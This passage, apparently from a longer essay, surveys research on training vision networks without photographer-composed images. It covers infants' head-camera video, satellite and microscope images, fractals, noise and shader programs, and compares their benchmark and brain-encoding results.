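| SAYCam, child Y, 137 hours | One child | 64.5 |
| None (untrained network) | | 18.6 |

The network trained on child S's video did as well as one trained on a tenth of ImageNet. The 194 hours of video contain about 3.5 million frames, 27 times as many images as the roughly 128,000 photographs in that tenth. The extra frames probably added little variety, because frames a fifth of a second apart are nearly identical and a small child spends much of the day in the same few rooms.

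The table also limits how much of the 30-point gap between child S and the full ImageNet could come from framing. Photographers had framed every picture in the random tenth of ImageNet, yet the network trained on it was also 30 points behind the full ImageNet one. The Kinetics clips are a closer match in length. People chose what to film in them, and the roughly 90,000 clips cover 700 kinds of action. Despite the deliberate framing and far greater variety of its clips, the Kinetics network beat child S's by less than 5 points. Small differences in the table are uncertain, however, because the results varied a good deal from task to task.

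Orhan and Lake found that the attention of the child's network spread into the background more than that of the ImageNet network. They measured this with CORe50, a collection of 50 objects filmed against 11 backgrounds. A classifier is trained on the objects against six of the backgrounds and tested on the other five, so a network that responds mainly to the background scores close to the 2 per cent expected from guessing. The child's network did worse on this test than the ImageNet network. This weakness looks like an effect of framing, but it may have another cause, because networks trained on a tenth or a hundredth of ImageNet also had less object-centred attention, although their training pictures were framed the same way. Orhan and Lake suggest that learning to ignore backgrounds may require seeing objects against many different ones.

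The network still learned broad categories. When Orhan and Lake averaged the features of each ImageNet class and plotted the 1,000 averages, dogs tended to lie near other dogs, and birds, vehicles, food and clothing formed their own groups. An untrained network showed little or no such grouping. Matches between individual pictures were rougher. The nearest neighbours of an elephant included dogs, primates and other mammals, and a thatched roof matched rolls of hay. Photographers had framed the test pictures, which may have made the groups easier to see, but not the images the network learned from. This is fairly direct evidence that a network can form some familiar categories without a photographer's help.

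The differences between methods are harder to interpret. DINO did best and the masked autoencoder worst, but most of these tests were linear probes, on which masked autoencoders usually do poorly. DINO also used its standard augmentations, which engineers had chosen.

Orhan and Lake estimate that SAYCam's 472 hours of video equal about 40 days of waking life, and that matching a child's real experience would take roughly a hundred times as much. Better cameras might also raise the scores, since many frames are blurred or dark.

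### Who aims a head camera

An infant's head camera tends to point where the infant is looking, even though no photographer aims it. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) describes recordings from 100 infants and cites evidence that young children turn their heads and eyes in the same direction, usually within half a second of each other. About 80 per cent of their gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the camera's picture, so an object near the middle of the frame is often one that the child was looking at. Lao argues that a centred object in a photograph reflects somebody's intention. A centred object in these recordings often does too, but the child intended to see it rather than show it to someone.

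Children also change what they see by picking things up. In *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, Tsutsui and Crandall (2021) recorded children and parents playing with 24 toys and found that the children's views of the toys varied more than the parents'. This may help explain why child A's and child Y's networks did about as well as the Ego4D network, which was trained on over 40 per cent more video from many more people.

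Adults also influence what the cameras record. For the recordings of 100 infants, parents fitted the cameras and decided when to switch them on. Parents also choose the toys, lay the table and carry the child from room to room. Orhan and Lake acknowledge that the child has already structured the video to some extent, but note that their networks, unlike children, can't choose what to look at next.

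Cropping the same video in different places is the cleanest way to test the effect of aim. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) describes such a test, using head-camera video and eye-tracking from 38 pairs of toddlers and carers. One training set follows the toddler's gaze, another simulates a gaze that moves at random, and a third has no eye movements. The homes, cameras and toys are the same in all three, so differences in variety or picture quality can't explain much. As the title states, the toddlers' own gaze helped the network learn objects. This supports the idea that centred objects help this kind of training, but it also means that they don't have to come from a photographer.

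Since 2024 researchers have had a larger collection, BabyView. By 2025 it contained more than 800 hours of video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). That is about 26 hours per child, compared with 157 in SAYCam, so BabyView covers many more homes but has much less video from each. The designers of its camera had some influence on framing, because they gave it a wider vertical view than earlier cameras. According to *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), one benefit of the wider view is that the picture is more likely to include what people are talking about.

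*EgoBabyVLM* trains its BabyView networks on pictures and language together, so their results can't isolate the effect of the camera. An image-only network trained on 194 hours drawn from BabyView's 31 children would be a useful comparison with child S's network. If it did much better, a shortage of different homes would be a likely reason for SAYCam's lower scores.

### Photographs, satellite pictures and cells

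Satellite and microscope images depend even less on a photographer's choices, and they show almost none of the subjects people usually photograph. Raugel and colleagues trained one copy of a DINOv3 network on everyday pictures, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope images, using 10 million images for each. They drew the everyday pictures at random from DINOv3's training collection, so those pictures had already passed through Instagram's moderation and DINOv3's selection. The satellite pictures show the ground from directly above at 0.6 metres per pixel, so a car is about seven pixels long and a dog one or two. The microscope images show glowing parts of cells, such as the nucleus.

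The brain recordings came from two groups of people. Eight had each seen 10,000 natural scenes in a brain scanner that locates activity precisely. Another four had seen 22,500 pictures of 1,800 kinds of object while sensors tracked the magnetic fields of their brains from moment to moment. The researchers put the network's features for the same pictures in a matrix $X$ and the brain responses in a matrix $Y$, then looked for the weights $W$ that minimise

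$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term measures the error in predicting the brain's responses, and the second penalizes large weights. The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to pictures left out of the fitting. For the full-sized DINOv3, the average score across the brain rose from 0.03 to 0.09 with training, and the best-predicted spot reached 0.45.

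Raugel and colleagues also checked whether a network's early layers matched early visual areas and early responses, and whether its later layers matched later ones. The network trained on everyday photographs did best here too. They attribute the smaller gains from satellite and cell images to visual features that very different kinds of images share. Edges and textures are likely examples.

A network can have a high encoding score without sorting pictures into human categories. Suppose a brain area responds strongly to outdoor pictures of a dog and a cup, and weakly to indoor pictures of the same things. If the outdoor pictures were brighter, a network with a single feature for brightness could predict these responses perfectly, yet it couldn't tell dogs from cups. The better predictions in the prefrontal cortex are more suggestive, since that area is far from the first stages of vision.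 But Raugel and colleagues didn't test whether the three networks group dogs with dogs, and they write that the meaning of the shared features remains an open question.

The networks trained on equal numbers of images, so quantity can't explain the advantage of everyday photographs, but subject matter, variety or picture format still could. Raugel and colleagues offer the simplest explanation, that everyday photographs resemble what people have seen all their lives. Pictures from an infant's head camera do too, but no photographer framed them. Training a fourth network on 10 million head-camera frames would show how much of the advantage depends on composed photographs.

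### Fractals

A program that generates images can remove objects as well as photographers. Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, used fractals, shapes that repeat their own pattern at smaller and smaller sizes. The program starts with a point $x$ and a few rules of the form

$$w_i(x) = A_i x + b_i$$

where $A_i$ rotates, stretches or squashes and $b_i$ shifts. It picks one of the rules at random, moves the point, draws a dot and repeats this about 200,000 times. With three rules that each move the point halfway towards a different corner of a triangle, for example, the dots form a triangle full of triangular holes.

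Kataoka and colleagues randomly chose two to eight rules for each category and made 1,000 images per category by slightly changing the numbers in the rules. They trained a ResNet-50 to predict each image's category. Every image has a label, so this isn't self-supervised learning, but the labels come from the rules and contain nothing about dogs or cups.

A network first trained on 10,000 categories of fractal images scored 77.3 per cent after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100's small photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-100 from scratch scored 62.7 per cent, and one first trained on ImageNet with labels scored 84.6 per cent. The benefit disappeared when labelled photographs were plentiful. On the full ImageNet, the fractal-trained network scored 71.5 per cent, below the 76.1 per cent of a network trained from scratch.

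In a second experiment, Kataoka and colleagues took a network trained on 1,000 fractal categories and froze more and more of its layers before training the rest on 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 82.7 per cent with nothing frozen, 77.5 with the first two of five blocks frozen, and 21.2 with all five frozen. Only the early layers, which typically detect edges and simple patterns, suited photographs well.

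Part of that collapse probably came from the labels, because a network that has to tell 1,000 fractals apart may develop final layers that are of little use for other tasks. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of network on fractals without labels, using MoCo v2, and a linear probe then reached 44.1 per cent on 100 ImageNet classes. That is about twice the earlier result, though the two groups may not have used the same classes.

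The number of fractals seems to matter little. *Scaling Backwards* (2024) reports that pre-training on just 1,000 fractal images worked at least as well as pre-training on the original million. The weakness of fractals therefore comes from what they contain. Framing is unlikely to be the cause, because each image is strongly object-centric, with a single shape on a black background.

### Noise and simple programs

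Baradad and colleagues tested many other kinds of generated image, all with contrastive training. One kind, called dead leaves, is a pile of overlapping circles, triangles and rectangles at random positions. Another is noise that shares some statistics with photographs. In most photographs, for example, a pattern of stripes twice as fine is about half as strong, so the noise has a similar balance of coarse and fine detail. A third kind comes from StyleGAN, a network designed to generate realistic pictures. They left it untrained and gave it random settings that produce edges and lines.

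For the main comparison, they trained a ResNet-50 with MoCo v2 on 1.3 million images of each generated kind, then ran a linear probe on ImageNet.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.5 |
| Places (photographs of scenes) | 55.6 |
| Four generated kinds together | 40.1 |
| Untrained StyleGAN | 38.1 |
| Noise with the statistics of photographs | 35.3 |
| Fractals | 23.9 |
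| Dead leaves | 20.0 |
| None (untrained network) | 4.4 |

A score of 40 per cent on 1,000 categories is remarkable for a network that had never processed a photograph before the test. None of the generating programs contains information about which things belong together, so the features that separate these categories must come from general visual structure, the network's design and the training task. The score is 27 points below that of a network trained on ImageNet, but the choice between one set of photographs and another accounts for 12 of those points. When the StyleGAN program kept producing new images throughout training, accuracy rose only from 38.1 to 38.9 per cent.

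Baradad and colleagues also asked which properties made a set of generated images useful. Variety mattered more than realism when a program couldn't provide both. Scenes from video-game software, for example, looked fairly natural but much alike, and sets of this kind did badly. The researchers measured realism as the share of generated images that resembled ImageNet's, and variety as the share of ImageNet's images that resembled generated ones. Realism had a correlation of −0.67 with accuracy, and variety had a correlation of 0.83.

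Accuracy also tended to be lower when two crops of an image were almost identical or had too little in common. In ImageNet, a centred subject such as a dog gives the crops something in common. A program can generate images with this property without a photographed subject, as long as each image has its own style that most of its crops share.

People still shaped these experiments. The recipe for the noise came from decades of measurements on photographs and television pictures, engineers had designed StyleGAN to draw realistic images, and the settings for MoCo v2 had worked well on ImageNet. But these choices contain much less information about human categories than a list of nouns or a dog breeder's photographs.

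### Images from graphics programs

In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues give the clearest account of which abilities vision models can learn without photographs. They used shaders, short graphics programs that draw abstract colours and textures. To vary the images more, they divided one shader image into regions by colour and used those regions as a stencil for combining two others. In the version that did best at classification, they also blended several of the resulting images.

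They trained small vision transformers with DINO and used k-NN tests, so no part of the system trained on real photographs.

| Training images | ImageNet | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.9 | 83.4 | 55.2 | 64.5 |
| Places | 47.3 | 59.5 | 19.1 | 47.8 |
| Shader images, combined and blended | 37.9 | 75.2 | 27.1 | 48.7 |
| None (untrained network) | 1.8 | 11.2 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

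On ImageNet's categories, replacing ImageNet with Places lowered the score by 21.6 points, and replacing Places with shader images lowered it by only another 9.4. People framed the photographs in both ImageNet and Places, so the larger drop came mainly from the change of subject. Shader images clearly outperformed Places on flowers and birds. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the Places network uses capacity on connections between things in scenes, which don't help with flowers. Shader images are also full of colour and texture, which are very useful for identifying flowers.

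In one test of visual similarity, people had decided which of two pictures looked more like a third. The best shader network agreed with them 82.4 per cent of the time, less than a point below the Places network, while guessing would agree half the time. In seven of ten collections of medical images, at least one network trained on generated images matched or beat the best published result for an ordinary network trained on that collection. On some scans of organs, however, these networks trailed the ImageNet network by 7 points or more.

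The shader networks could often separate an object from its background too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the main directions in each network's features with COCO's human-drawn outlines. These directions explained 55.9 per cent of the variation in the outlines for the best shader network, 62.1 per cent for a network trained on Places and 36.7 per cent for an untrained network. A zebra stands out from grass by its pattern alone, so a network can find its outline without having learned what a zebra is.

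Grouping parts of one object that look different was much harder for the shader network. In a photograph of a bicycle, the networks trained on photographs gave the centre of a wheel and its spokes similar features, while the shader network gave them different ones. It also gave different features to the face and hand of a dial. As a result, the shader network sometimes matched part of an object to a similar-looking part of something else, and it did poorly at labelling regions of a picture by finding similar regions in other pictures.

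Photographs help here because DINO learns by matching crops of the same image. One crop of a bicycle may show the centre of a wheel and another the spokes. From many bicycles, DINO can learn that these parts belong together, even though they look nothing alike. It cannot learn this from shader images, however many there are, but it could from a child's head-camera video if the child saw enough bicycles. A photographer who fills the frame with a bicycle makes it more likely that both crops land on it.
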